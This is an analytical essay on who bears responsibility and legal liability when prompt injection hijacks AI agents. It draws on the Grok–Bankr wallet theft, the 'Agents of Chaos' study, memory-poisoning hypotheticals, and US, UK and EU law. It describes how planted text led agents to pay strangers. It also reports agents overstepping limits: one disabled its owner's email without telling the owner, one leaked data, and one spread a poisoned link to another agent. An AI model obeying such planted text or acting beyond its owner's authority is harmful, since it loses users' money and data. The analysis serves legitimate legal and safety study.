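Intent is the obvious criterion for choosing among the causes. The attacker hid a payment order in code, sold the tokens at once and deleted the X account within minutes. There is no sign that xAI, Bankr or X wanted the transfer to happen. H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré observed in *Causation in the Law* (1959) that when someone deliberately exploits a situation, people ordinarily call that act the cause and treat the earlier steps as background.

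The exception is anyone whose job was to prevent the exploitation. A house-sitter who leaves the door unlocked can't excuse it by blaming the burglar. Bankr had blocked Grok's replies to stop this kind of theft, so the attacker's intent doesn't excuse Bankr for dropping the block.

Intent also doesn't help decide who is responsible when nobody meant any harm. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) describes an agent called Lobstar Wilde that sent about 52 million tokens, worth about $450,000 by its operator's estimate, to a stranger who had asked for about $320. Reports treated this as an error. The loss was more than twice the loss from Grok's wallet, though no thief was involved.

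The paper proposes a check that avoids the question of which party caused the harm. An operator registers a spending limit or a list of permitted recipients in advance, and a program compares each recorded payment with it. The result for the Grok payment would depend on the recipient and the amount, regardless of how the attacker persuaded the agents. But someone must register the limit or list first, and it is unclear who would have done so for a wallet that xAI never set up.

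### Control over the part that failed

The parties disagree about which part failed. In its statement, Bankr treats the wallet as Grok's own. It says that "whoever controls that account controls the wallet" and that Bankr doesn't hold the keys. On this view, a stranger tricked the wallet's holder into ordering a payment, and Bankr merely processed it.

Cryptoast's *Plus de 200 000 dollars volés à une IA* quotes a commentator called Vadim, who takes the opposite view that Bankr had operational control of the wallet, xAI held no keys, and Grok only generates text, which Bankr executed. Both sides could be right about the keys, since The Block reports that Bankr relies on Privy, an outside service that links X logins to wallets. But Bankr's software could trigger a payment whenever it read a suitable reply, without anyone at xAI taking part.

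xAI did control what Grok posted. It could have stopped Grok from publishing replies addressed to a payment bot. According to The Block, people could also manage their Bankr wallets on its website with their X login, so xAI could presumably have moved the money somewhere safer. However, Grok seems to have done roughly what its user asked, and users may ask for a translation. The attacker had no authority over the wallet, and Bankr's bot was the one that took a stranger's words for an order from the holder. That makes the bot the confused deputy, even though Bankr's statement says the injection worked on Grok. The AI Incident Database reports that the attacker also asked Grok to relay the message to Bankr. If so, xAI has a little more to answer for, but without the original post nobody can tell how much of the order Grok added.

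The OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the organisation's incident monitor, attributes the harm to "the AI system's malfunction". This is misleading, because Grok decoded a message and Bankr's bot paid an order it accepted as valid. As with the compiler at Tymshare, the trouble came from a permission, since Grok's replies were only text until Bankr let them trigger payments. Bankr therefore bears most of the responsibility under the test of control.

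### Cheapest prevention

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) for placing the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. Apart from the attacker, who only had to do nothing, that was Bankr. It had already written the block and needed only to carry it over. Suppose that checking for it during the rewrite would have taken $1,000 of an engineer's time. BeInCrypto puts the value of the stolen tokens at about $174,000, so the check was worth making if the chance of such a theft was above

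1,000 / 174,000 ≈ 0.6%.

A user had already extracted money through Grok on the day DRB launched, so the chance was surely higher than that. Even if only the missing 20% counts as the loss, the threshold is about 3%.

Prevention would have been a greater burden for xAI. It can't know every service that might act on Grok's words, and a filter that removed anything resembling a command would spoil ordinary translations. X had the power to block payment bots altogether. OECD's *X Bans AI-Driven InfoFi Apps After Spam Crisis, Causing Crypto Token Crash* (2026) reports that in January 2026 X withdrew access from a group of apps that were generating AI spam, which immediately closed several products and caused related tokens to fall sharply. Blocking every payment bot to protect one wallet would have been very expensive.

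Control and ease of prevention both point to Bankr, but a disputed detail could shift the second to xAI. Bankr offers a setting that stops its bot from acting on an account's replies on X. BeInCrypto presents this as a response to the theft, while CryptoSlate describes it as already available. If the setting existed before 4 May, xAI could have prevented the theft with almost no effort, although the part that failed was still Bankr's. That would give xAI some of the blame, provided it knew about the wallet. However, a company that creates wallets for people without asking them can't fairly expect them to look for its safety settings.

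| Party | Necessary for the loss? | Meant the harm? | Controlled the part that failed? | Could have prevented it cheaply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Yes | Yes | No, only exploited it | Yes, by not stealing |
| xAI | Yes | No | Only Grok's replies | Only if the setting already existed |
| Bankr | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, by keeping its block |
| X | Yes | No | No | No |

The attacker is responsible if we judge by intent, and Bankr is responsible if we judge by the other two criteria. The attacker can be fully to blame for stealing while Bankr is also to blame for carelessness, because there is no reason to think there is a fixed amount of blame to share out. The criteria conflict when somebody has to bear a loss that the attacker won't repay. In this case that loss was about a fifth of the tokens, or roughly $35,000, and the law has its own rules for dividing it.

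### Many hands, responsibility gaps and crumple zones

When many officials contribute to a government's decision, it is hard to say who is responsible for the outcome. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this "the problem of many hands" in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). He rejected both blaming only those at the top and blaming every member of the group. He argued that people are responsible for what they personally contributed, unless they acted in ignorance or under compulsion.

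Thompson's approach works well between the parties to the Grok theft, because there are few of them and their contributions are fairly clear. It works less well inside Bankr. The engineer who rewrote the agent may not have known that the old version ignored Grok, and the founder, who did know, may not have written the new code. Each would then have some excuse, even though Bankr as a company knew of the danger and removed the protection. The objection to the approach is that an organisation can be at fault even when no single member clearly is. In that case it makes more sense to hold the company responsible than to keep looking for a guilty employee.

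Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that nobody is responsible for some of the harms that learning machines cause. A machine that learns from experience can behave in ways that its makers couldn't predict and its operators can't control, and people are normally responsible only for what they can control. One objection is that people can foresee a type of failure without foreseeing the particular instance, just as the owner of an aggressive dog can foresee that it may bite someone without knowing whom.

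In *Acting with AI*, a paper on how courts should treat harm by agents, Yao (2026) accepts this objection up to a point. It helps to establish that somebody had a duty of care, but not how to divide the fault among several parties. Yao instead looks for the point at which an agent departed from the task its user had authorised. That works for an assistant that was supposed to book a flight and bought something else. It is harder to apply to Grok's wallet, because nobody at xAI appears to have given Bankr a task. Matthias's gap hardly arises there, since Bankr had seen much the same thing happen fourteen months earlier.

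In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the person closest to an automated system can take the blame for a failure over which they had little control. This protects the system, much as a car's crumple zone protects the passengers in a crash. Her examples include the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the pilots of Air France flight 447.

No person stood between Grok's reply and Bankr's payment. xAI came closest to being a crumple zone, because Bankr's statement made it the formal controller of a wallet it hadn't opened. But the term assumes that the person had little control, and sometimes the nearest person was careless, like a manager who approves a payment after a specific warning. Whether the term fits depends on how much the person could have done, which is usually what the parties are arguing about.

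### Owners and outsiders in "Agents of Chaos"

Bankr's mistake was unusually clear. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes incidents in which responsibility is harder to assign. Twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to break six OpenClaw agents, each of which had long-term memory, a command line and access to the chat service Discord. People gave the agents most of their high-level direction. Each agent had an owner, who set it up and could change its permissions, and the study calls everyone else a non-owner.

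The agents that Shapira and colleagues tested often failed to distinguish between the people giving them instructions. Some ran file commands for anyone whose request didn't look openly harmful. One refused to give out a Social Security number but then forwarded the entire email thread that contained it. The researchers conclude that the agents tended to satisfy whoever spoke most urgently, recently or coercively. Because the researchers were looking for weaknesses, their cases show that these failures can happen but not how often.

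Shapira and colleagues discuss fault using a case in which a non-owner asked an agent called Ash to protect a secret. Ash had no tool for deleting a single email, so it disabled its whole email system without telling its owner. It also revealed in a public channel that the secret existed. They ask whether the fault lies with the non-owner, the agent, the owner who set no access controls, the developers of OpenClaw, or the company that trained the model. They leave the question open, and say that agents can produce outcomes for which "no single human actor can reasonably claim responsibility".

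No single person was responsible, but several people could each have been partly responsible. The owner was mainly responsible, judged by who had control and who could most easily have prevented the harm, because the agents had no restrictions on their tools and the owner could have changed that with little effort. Intent is less useful here than in the Grok theft, because someone who wants a secret kept is not necessarily asking an agent to destroy a mailbox. The model produced that remedy and no person chose it, so Matthias's argument has more force here.

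The agent's output was certainly one of the causes. Shapira and colleagues don't claim that AI agents are moral agents, and they use "responsibility" only for people and institutions. This seems sensible for practical purposes, because Ash can't compensate its owner for the lost mailbox, while the people who trained it and gave it access might be able to.

### If the order had come from a memory

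Suppose the attacker had planted a false note in Grok's memory in early April, saying that a certain address was the wallet's savings account. On 4 May an innocent user asks Grok whether the wallet's tokens are safe. Grok relies on the note and tells Bankr's bot to move them to that address, which belongs to the attacker.

The attacker is just as much to blame, but the innocent user is now also a but-for cause of the harm. That user's message came immediately before the payment, so suspicion would fall on them first. They fit Elish's crumple zone much better than anyone in the real case does. The attacker's original post might have disappeared weeks earlier, although the address that received the tokens would still be a lead.

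xAI would have much more to answer for. In the real theft, Grok appears to have decoded a message that a user gave it. In this version, Grok would produce an order that its user never requested, because of a false belief in a memory that xAI had designed. xAI would also have had weeks in which to find the note. Bankr would still be at fault for obeying Grok, and its old block would still have prevented the loss.

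If the false note were in Bankr's own memory, responsibility would shift back to Bankr. Grok might not need to say anything, in which case blocking its replies would make no difference and xAI would have had no part in the failure. A fixed list of permitted recipients, kept outside the memory, would have stopped the payment in either case.

Memory can also spread the harm to people who never dealt with the attacker. In another case Shapira and colleagues describe, a non-owner planted in an agent's memory a link to a "constitution", a document of rules that the non-owner could still edit to give the agent new orders without a new attack. The agent then shared the link with a second agent without being asked. Even if the first agent's owner had deleted the link from that agent's memory, the second agent would still have had it.

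## Who is legally liable for what a hijacked agent does?

An attacker who steals through someone else's agent owes the money back and has almost certainly committed a crime. This rarely helps the victim, who usually can't find the attacker. It is also less clear which crime the attacker has committed, because some computer-crime laws assume that an intruder breaks in, and writing a sentence on a web page is not breaking in.

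As of early December 2026, no published judgment appears to deal with an agent hijacked with planted text. In August, a US appeals court found "little to no existing caselaw" on responsibility for AI agents (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). Lawyers therefore have to reason from older rules about hacking, carelessness and faulty products, and from a few cases that involve chatbots and agents but no hijacking.

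### Is planting text a computer crime?

The main US law against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 (CFAA). Its best-known offences involve accessing a computer without authorisation. According to Mondaq's *Web Scraping Digest*, the Supreme Court in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) compared authorisation to a gate that is either up or down, meaning that a person either may enter a given part of the system or may not.

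In the candle company example, the attacker broke into a supplier's website to alter it. An attacker who puts hostile text on their own page doesn't need to break into anything, because the victim's agent visits the page and brings the text into its own context. If a court takes "access" to mean entering a system, it could well find that the page's author never accessed the victim's computer.

Prosecutors could also use a separate CFAA offence, which punishes anyone who knowingly transmits information, code or a command and thereby intentionally causes damage to a computer without authorisation, whether or not they accessed it. Damage includes any impairment to the integrity of data, which arguably covers a false note in an agent's memory. Federal law also treats a person who wilfully causes someone else to carry out a forbidden act as having done it personally, and a prosecutor might argue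 that this extends to acts carried out through a machine. If the attacker wanted money, wire fraud may fit better than any computer offence.

Parts of British law fit more easily. The Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to do an unauthorised act to a computer with intent to make its data less reliable, which fairly describes memory poisoning. The Fraud Act 2006 deals with the objection that nobody can deceive a machine by providing that a person can make a false representation to a system that responds without human involvement.

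Much planted text serves purposes other than theft. Some site owners, for example, hide instructions to keep AI companies from collecting their content. An owner who tells a visiting bot to output nonsense intends to spoil its work, which comes close to the wording of the CFAA's damage offence. But the owner didn't invite the bot, and a prosecutor would have little reason to bring the case. The businesses whose "Summarize with AI" buttons told assistants to remember their companies seem more exposed to laws against deceptive marketing.

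A victim can also sue under the CFAA, but only if the loss is at least $5,000, according to *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), an article by the US law firm Dickinson Wright. The candle company's £1,840 is well below that. The Act also defines loss mainly as the cost of investigating and repairing the damage, so the stolen money might not count.

The greater obstacle is finding an attacker to sue. Third Way, a US think tank, estimated in 2018 that about three in every thousand reported cyber incidents led to an arrest. Even a known attacker may live abroad or have spent the money. The Grok theft was unusual because most of the tokens came back. Most victims will have to bear the loss themselves or look for someone else who is liable.

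### Who acts when an agent acts?

The August ruling came in *Amazon v. Perplexity*, a case about an agent that was doing what its users wanted. Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a browser called Comet, which runs on the user's computer and includes an Assistant that can shop on Amazon. The Assistant takes screenshots, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on how to navigate the site. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the CFAA and a similar California law, and in March 2026 a district court barred the Assistant from Amazon's site while the case continued.

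On 4 August the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, lifted the order. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) quotes the court's central finding that it was "the user who 'accessed' Amazon's computers". Amazon had argued that the Assistant's actions were Perplexity's because Perplexity's servers directed them. The judges replied that the Assistant, however advanced, is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes".

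This protects developers to some extent, but it is unclear how the ruling would apply to a hijacking. If an agent is only a tool, somebody has to be using it, and a hijacked agent has both a user who started the task and an attacker who redirected it. Suppose a hijacked agent breaks into another company's server. If courts treat the user as the one using the tool, a person who only asked for a summary of a web page has "accessed" a computer they had never heard of. That person would probably be safe from prosecution, because the CFAA requires intent and the judges were already worried about exposing ordinary users to criminal charges. If courts treat the attacker as the one using the tool, the ruling would make it easier to prosecute someone who planted text on their own page.

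The judges decided only what "access" meant on the facts before them. They left open whether Perplexity could be liable under other laws, including tort law, which covers civil wrongs such as negligence. Eric Goldman, a law professor who commented on the ruling alongside McCarthy, thinks it gives courts reason to examine what a provider does to help its users. At some point that nobody has defined yet, the provider would count as the one acting instead of the user. He expects inconsistent judgments and high defence costs.

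MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit left its ruling in place on 10 September. Eslinger's *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (2026) reports that on 1 December a district judge trimmed Amazon's amended suit but let its claims about the Assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed. The August ruling relied on the browser running on the user's own computer. Many agents run on servers belonging to the company that offers them, which makes it harder to say that only the user gained access.

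### "The AI did it"

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, held the airline liable for what its chatbot told a customer. Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, asked the chatbot about bereavement fares, and it wrongly replied that a passenger could apply for the discount after buying the ticket. Air Canada refused to pay and argued, as the tribunal understood it, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected the argument, found that the airline had carelessly given false information, and awarded Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees.

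A Canadian small-claims decision doesn't bind US courts, though its reasoning may persuade them, and Dickinson Wright expects them to reach the same result. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of US law, treats a program as an instrument of whoever uses it, not as a legal agent. An employer can sometimes avoid liability by showing that an employee was acting for their own purposes, but a company can't make that argument about a tool.

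No outsider had interfered with Air Canada's chatbot. If a stranger had planted the false rule on a page the chatbot read, the airline would still have given its passenger, Moffatt, the wrong answer. But Moffatt won by showing that the airline had not taken reasonable care, which would be harder to show if the airline had made a serious effort to keep strangers' text out.

Contract law gives the agent's owner less protection. Nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which an "electronic agent" can make a binding contract that no human has reviewed. If a hijacked agent orders 500 kettles from an honest shop, its owner is probably bound by the purchase. A buyer can often cancel a purchase caused by a third party's fraud, but usually not once an innocent seller has relied on the deal.

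California has banned the Air Canada defence by statute. According to the law firm Baker Botts, Assembly Bill 316 took effect on 1 January 2026 and added section 1714.46 to the state's Civil Code. Under that section, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still use other defences, including evidence on causation, foreseeability and the fault of others.

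| Argument by a defendant in California | Can the defendant use it? |
|---|---|
| The agent decided by itself to send the money | No |
| A stranger hijacked the agent in a way we could not have foreseen | Yes |
| The developer sold us a model that obeys strangers | Yes, to reduce our share of the fault |
| The user ignored a clear warning | Yes, to reduce our share of the fault |

The ban on claiming that the agent acted on its own therefore has little effect on hijackings, because an operator whose agent obeyed a planted instruction can argue instead that somebody else was controlling it. The statute also does not make anyone liable, so the injured person still has to prove that the defendant was careless, sold a defective product or broke some other rule.

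### Carelessness that lets a criminal in

An outsider with no contract would most likely sue for negligence. Suppose a landlord uses an AI agent that manages deliveries to a block of flats and can unlock the front door. A thief sends a delivery notice with hidden text that gets the agent to unlock the door at 3 a.m., then does $20,000 of damage to a tenant's flat.

Under section 449 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1965), careless defendants generally can't escape liability by blaming a criminal if the danger of that crime is what made their conduct careless. In *Kline v. 1500 Massachusetts Avenue* (1970), an appeals court held a Washington, D.C. landlord liable for an intruder's attack on a tenant. The landlord had once kept a doorman on duty day and night, but let this protection lapse while crime in the hallways increased. Bankr's case is similar in one respect, since it dropped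 its block on Grok's replies after it had seen a user extract money through them.

The rule depends on whether the defendant could have foreseen the crime. A landlord who installed a door agent in 2022 might have been able to argue that they could not. That argument would be much weaker today, because the NCSC has advised organisations since December 2025 to assume that some injections will succeed, and developers now publish the success rates of attacks on their own models.

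The tenant must also show that the landlord failed to take reasonable care. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand suggested that a party is careless if

B < P × L,

where B is the cost of a precaution, P the probability of harm without it and L the size of the loss. Suppose the landlord could have had a resident confirm every unlocking at night, for $500 a year. This would be worth doing if the yearly chance of such a break-in was above 500 / 20,000 = 2.5%. In the Gray Swan tests, ten attempts produced at least one success 4.9% of the time against Claude Fable 5 and 0.7% against Claude Fable 5.1. If one thief a year makes ten attempts, the landlord is careless with the older model and not with the newer one. Juries don't work this way, and the thief decides how many attempts to make. Still, published test results are likely to be important evidence in such a case.

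The tenant could also sue the developer for negligence or argue that the model was a defective product. US courts have not settled whether software counts as a product. Dickinson Wright cites *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), in which a federal court in Florida let product liability claims against a chatbot company go forward.

Suppose the tenant wins, and the jury assigns 70% of the fault to the thief, 20% to the landlord and 10% to the developer, but nobody ever finds the thief. The amount the tenant recovers depends on the state:

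- **Each defendant pays only its own share.** The tenant gets $6,000 and bears the other $14,000.
- **Any liable defendant can owe the whole financial loss.** California has this rule. The tenant can collect all $20,000 from the landlord, who may then try to recover part of it from the developer.
- **A party that failed to guard against a specific crime also covers the criminal's share.** The *Restatement (Third) of Torts* recommends this where a state doesn't already make every defendant liable for the whole. The landlord would owe $18,000.

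Because attackers are so hard to find, this choice can matter more to a victim than whether a jury sets the operator's share of fault at 20% or 30%.

The tenant has a good claim partly because the thief damaged physical property. Under the economic loss rule, US courts usually reject negligence claims from victims who lost only money, unless the parties had a special relationship. California's Supreme Court applied the rule in 2019 to businesses that lost customers when a long gas leak drove residents out of a Los Angeles neighbourhood. They could recover nothing in negligence because the leak had not injured anyone at the businesses or damaged their property. The rule is a serious problem for victims of hijacked agents, since most of the attacks described so far targeted money or information.

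The three customers whose refunds went to a stranger have a simpler claim. The shop owed them the money, and paying a thief doesn't cancel that debt, so they can demand payment without proving that anyone was careless.

### Proposals in Congress

No federal statute deals specifically with liability for AI agents. Several proposals would change that, and none had become law by early December 2026.

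The bill that names agents most directly is the AI Agent Accountability Act, which Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced on 1 October. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* describes its main provisions. An operator would be liable under the CFAA if it knowingly ran an agent that recklessly caused hacking damage. A developer would face criminal and civil liability if it knew or had reason to know that its agent could hack, but failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. Federal and state attorneys general could also sue to stop either of them.

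The CFAA requires intent, which protects a company that did not know what its agent was doing. The bill is meant to close that gap. It could matter if an attacker hijacks an agent and uses it to break into somebody else's system. An operator that gave the agent wide permissions and ignored published warnings might count as reckless, while a careful operator that fell victim to a clever attack probably would not. Developers' liability would depend largely on whether "reasonable safeguards" include training a model to resist injection. The bill would do little for the candle company, because its agent made an ordinary payment and did not hack anything.

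Other proposals focus on developers. The AI LEAD Act would classify AI systems as products and make developers liable if their lack of reasonable care led to harm (Reason, *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI*, 2025). Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, 2026). The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties (Transformer, *The strongest AI bills yet*, December 2026). Depending on its final wording, the bill could cover hijackings, since developers don't intend them.

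Senate bill S. 5051 would have NIST, the US standards agency, identify or develop ways to verify which agent took an action and whether its user had agreed. This would help a victim find out whose agent did the damage, which took Hugging Face and OpenAI a week. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) expects liability disputes if prompt injection manipulates an agent that the bill covers.

### Faulty software in the European Union

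The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes it much easier for some victims to claim. A person harmed by a defective product must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. The directive covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. It counts software as a product, including AI systems that customers use over the internet, and it counts AI developers as manufacturers. A company that builds a product for its own use is also a manufacturer, so a landlord who assembled the door agent in-house could be liable. Free software developed or shared outside business is exempt, but a company that builds it into a commercial product is liable for its defects.

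A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect. Courts must take account of any security requirements that apply and of the product's ability to learn after its release, which should include an agent's memory. A security weakness can itself be a defect. A warning can't make an unsafe product safe, so a developer can't avoid liability just by warning that its agent may follow instructions hidden in web pages. A product also isn't defective merely because a better one exists, so a court couldn't find Claude Opus 5 defective just because Fable 5.1 resists more attacks.

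No court has decided how much resistance to injection the public is entitled to expect. A model that obeys one hostile text in a thousand may be about as safe as developers can currently make it. That failure rate would probably be safe enough for an agent that summarises delivery notices, but perhaps not for one that controls the front door. A court would have to judge the whole product, including its permissions.

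Manufacturers have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge of the time. This defence is unlikely to help with prompt injection, which researchers have known about since 2022. It depends on whether anyone could have discovered the problem, so it doesn't matter that nobody can fully prevent it. A manufacturer would do better to argue that its product was never defective, because the public can't expect an agent to be more secure than anyone can make it.

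The directive is clearest about attackers. Under Article 13, a manufacturer's liability is not reduced because a third party's act also contributed to the damage. Recital 55, part of the explanatory text, gives the example of someone exploiting a security vulnerability. If the tenant lived in Lyon, the thief's 70% share of the fault would not reduce what the manufacturer owed. The victim's carelessness can reduce the amount, for instance if they failed to install an update that would have prevented the harm.

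If the model and the software around it come from different companies, the tenant can claim the full amount from either, provided both products were defective. The model's developer can escape liability by proving that the defect came from the design of the product the other company built around the model. Both sides in such a dispute could use Pulipaka and colleagues' finding that a model's vulnerability depends heavily on the software around it.

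A manufacturer can usually also avoid liability if the defect arose after the product went on sale, but not if it was caused by software the manufacturer still controls or by a missing security update. A poisoned note may enter an agent's memory months after the sale, but the weakness that let it in was probably there from the start.

The directive also eases the problems of proof described earlier. Once a claimant has shown that the claim is plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, such as session logs. If the defendant refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that the defect, or its link to the harm, is likely. Under the explanatory text, the claimant doesn't have to explain the inner workings of an AI system. The defendant can try to rebut any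 of these presumptions.

The duty to disclose applies only to evidence that the defendant still has, so a company that routinely erased its logs after 30 days has not refused to disclose them. Its product would be presumed defective only if Union or national law required the company to keep such records, or if the claimant could use the rule on excessive difficulty.

### What the directive leaves out

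Only individuals can claim under the European Union's directive, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property not used exclusively for work, or the loss or corruption of data not used for work. Purely financial losses and breaches of privacy don't qualify on their own.

| What the hijacked agent does | Can the victim claim under the directive? |
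|---|---|
| Lets in a thief who wrecks a tenant's flat | Yes, for the damaged belongings; less clearly for stolen ones |
| Deletes a family's photos | Yes, for example for the cost of recovering them |
| Deletes a company's customer records | No |
| Sends a user's savings to a stranger | Probably not, because the loss is purely financial |
| Leaks a patient's medical records | No, but data protection law may apply |
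| Pays the candle company's false invoice | No |

The directive therefore excludes many of the harms that people attacking agents are most likely to seek. Victims can still use other laws, such as the EU's data protection regulation, which lets people claim compensation from an organisation that mishandles their personal data. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case in which hackers had published data that Bulgaria's tax agency held on millions of people. It found that the agency was not excused merely because criminals had published the data, and that the agency had to prove its security measures were appropriate. An operator whose hijacked agent leaked customers' data would probably have to prove the same.

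For purely financial losses, Europeans mostly depend on contracts and on their own country's rules about fault. The European Commission proposed a second directive in 2022 to make fault-based claims over AI easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

The new product rules are in a directive, which takes effect through each country's own laws. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to pass those laws. In a country that misses the deadline, victims generally can't rely on the directive itself to sue a private company. The 1985 rules continue to apply to products that went on the market before the deadline. However, a substantially modified product counts as new, so a major upgrade to an existing assistant could bring it under the new rules.

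### What the contracts provide

Developers' terms mostly place the risk on customers. National Law Review's *Meta's New Commercial Terms* reports that Meta's terms, in force since 30 October 2026, make business customers entirely responsible for AI errors. The terms apply to any company with a Facebook page, an advertising account or a WhatsApp Business number, and continued use counts as acceptance.

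Anthropic's commercial terms divide the risk by type of claim. ConductAtlas, a website that analyses companies' terms, quotes the version last updated in May 2026. Customers must defend Anthropic against outsiders' claims related to data that they or their users supply, or to use that breaks Anthropic's rules. In return, Anthropic defends paying customers against claims that its service or outputs violate intellectual property rights. That promise would rarely help the operator of a hijacked agent, because the victim is more likely to complain about lost money than about copyright. The customer's duty to defend Anthropic could be costly. If a hostile web page hijacks the agent, Anthropic could argue that the page is part of the customer's data because the customer's software sent it to the model, while the customer would answer that a stranger wrote it.

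Anthropic's consumer terms make the user responsible for "all Actions", which they define as things the service does on the user's behalf, based on the user's inputs. A user whose agent paid a thief could argue that the payment was neither on their behalf nor based on anything they had typed. Nobody appears to have tested this argument in court.

OpenAI's agreement with businesses has a clause denying that OpenAI acts as their agent, according to Loyal Agents, a project that compared the terms of AI assistants. A human agent, such as a lawyer or a broker, owes the client loyalty and care, and clauses like this are meant to keep customers from expecting the same of the company. In the four consumer products the project examined, a paid subscription did not materially change how the terms divided the risk.

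Larger customers can negotiate. In *Contracting Opportunities And Challenges For Emerging Agentic AI Companies* (2026), Mayer Brown advises companies that sell agents to list the systems an agent may use and the points at which a person must approve its actions. Without such a list, the firm warns, a seller may be liable for its agent's actions through warranties or a duty of care that covers everything the agent might foreseeably do.

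Many sellers build their agents on another company's model and say they can't make promises about it. Mondaq's *Agentic AI Supply Risk* notes that software suppliers once said the same about cloud providers, and that customers resisted because the supplier had chosen the provider and charged for the combined service. It suggests that customers accept a narrower promise about the model but insist on firm promises about what the seller controls, including the agent's permissions and records. Those firm promises would also do most to limit a hijacking and explain it afterwards.

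These terms don't bind outsiders, so the tenant, who never agreed to them, can still sue both the landlord and the developer. The terms affect only who reimburses whom afterwards. If the developer pays the tenant $20,000 and the landlord has promised to cover such claims but has only $5,000 left, the developer bears the other $15,000. Under the European directive, a manufacturer can't use a contract to limit its liability, even toward its own customers.

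### Who bears the £1,840?

The candle company's claim is about as weak as a victim's claim can be. The only harm was a payment to the wrong person.

If the company were in France or Ireland, the new product rules would not help, even if the assistant was clearly defective, because the claimant is a business, the loss is purely financial, and the assistant was used only for work. In the United States, the economic loss rule would probably defeat a negligence claim against the developer. English law, which seems the natural choice for a company that pays in pounds, has a similar rule.

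The company's remaining option is its contract with the supplier. If it built the assistant on a rented model, the model developer's terms probably put the risk on the company, and the company itself allowed payments to new accounts. If it bought a finished assistant, it might argue that the seller failed to provide reasonable security. Where English law governs a standard contract between businesses, a court can strike out an unreasonable clause that limits the seller's liability, but legal fees would soon exceed the £1,840 at stake.

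The company could also try to recover its loss from the supplier whose website the attacker altered. The supplier may have been careless about security, but it didn't write the sentence about pre-approved invoices or send the false invoice. A court would probably find that the supplier had no duty to protect its customers' assistants from text on its own site, though this too is untested.

The bank may be a better source of compensation. Since October 2024, UK payment firms have had to reimburse individuals, small charities and very small businesses that fraudsters trick into making bank transfers, up to £85,000 per claim. A candle company with fewer than ten staff might qualify. The rules are written for cases where a fraudster deceives the customer, but here the fraudster deceived the customer's software, so the bank could dispute the claim. It could also refuse if it considered the company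 grossly negligent for letting an assistant pay strangers unsupervised.

The dispute would be different if the company had really ordered the boxes and the false bank details had diverted the payment. The supplier would still want its money, and the two businesses would have to settle which of them bore the loss. American courts have decided many such cases that didn't involve AI. In *Beau Townsend Ford v. Don Hinds Ford* (2018), a hacker got into a car dealer's email and sent a buyer false bank details, and the buyer wired more than $700,000 to the hacker. A federal appeals court sent the case back to the lower court to weigh each side's carelessness. In the candle company's case, a court would weigh the supplier's poorly secured website against the company's failure to phone before making its first payment to a new account.

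## How can a hijacking be told from a false excuse or from the model's own error?

If the candle company asked its bank to refund the £1,840, it would have to explain that an attacker had planted a false note in its assistant's memory. The bank might wonder whether the assistant had made a mistake, or whether somebody at the company had told it to pay a friend and then invented the attacker. The payment would be the same in all three cases. Because a real injection can leave very little evidence, people whose agents were never hijacked can claim one with little risk of being disproved.

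A harmful output may result from text planted by someone with no authority over the agent, a fault in the model or its instructions, or a deliberate request by the user or operator. Criminal courts have dealt with similar uncertainty about ordinary computers for more than twenty years.

### Blaming a Trojan horse

A Trojan horse is a program that looks useful but hides a harmful function, such as letting an outsider control the computer. *The Trojan Horse Defense in Cybercrime Cases* (Brenner, Carrier and Henninger, 2005) describes four cases from 2003 in which defendants blamed malicious software. The best known is that of Aaron Caffrey, a 19-year-old from Dorset, England. In September 2001 an attack froze the Port of Houston's web server. Prosecutors said Caffrey had been aiming at a chatroom user who had insulted the United States. Both sides agreed the attack came from his computer, but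 Caffrey said other hackers had taken control of it.

Police experts found attack tools on Caffrey's computer but no Trojan. The computer also held a list of 11,608 addresses of vulnerable servers and a suspicious script signed by someone called Aaron, according to ZDNet's *The case of the Trojan Wookiee*. The defence argued that the Trojan could have erased itself. The prosecution replied that no such technology existed, and the jury acquitted Caffrey after about three hours.

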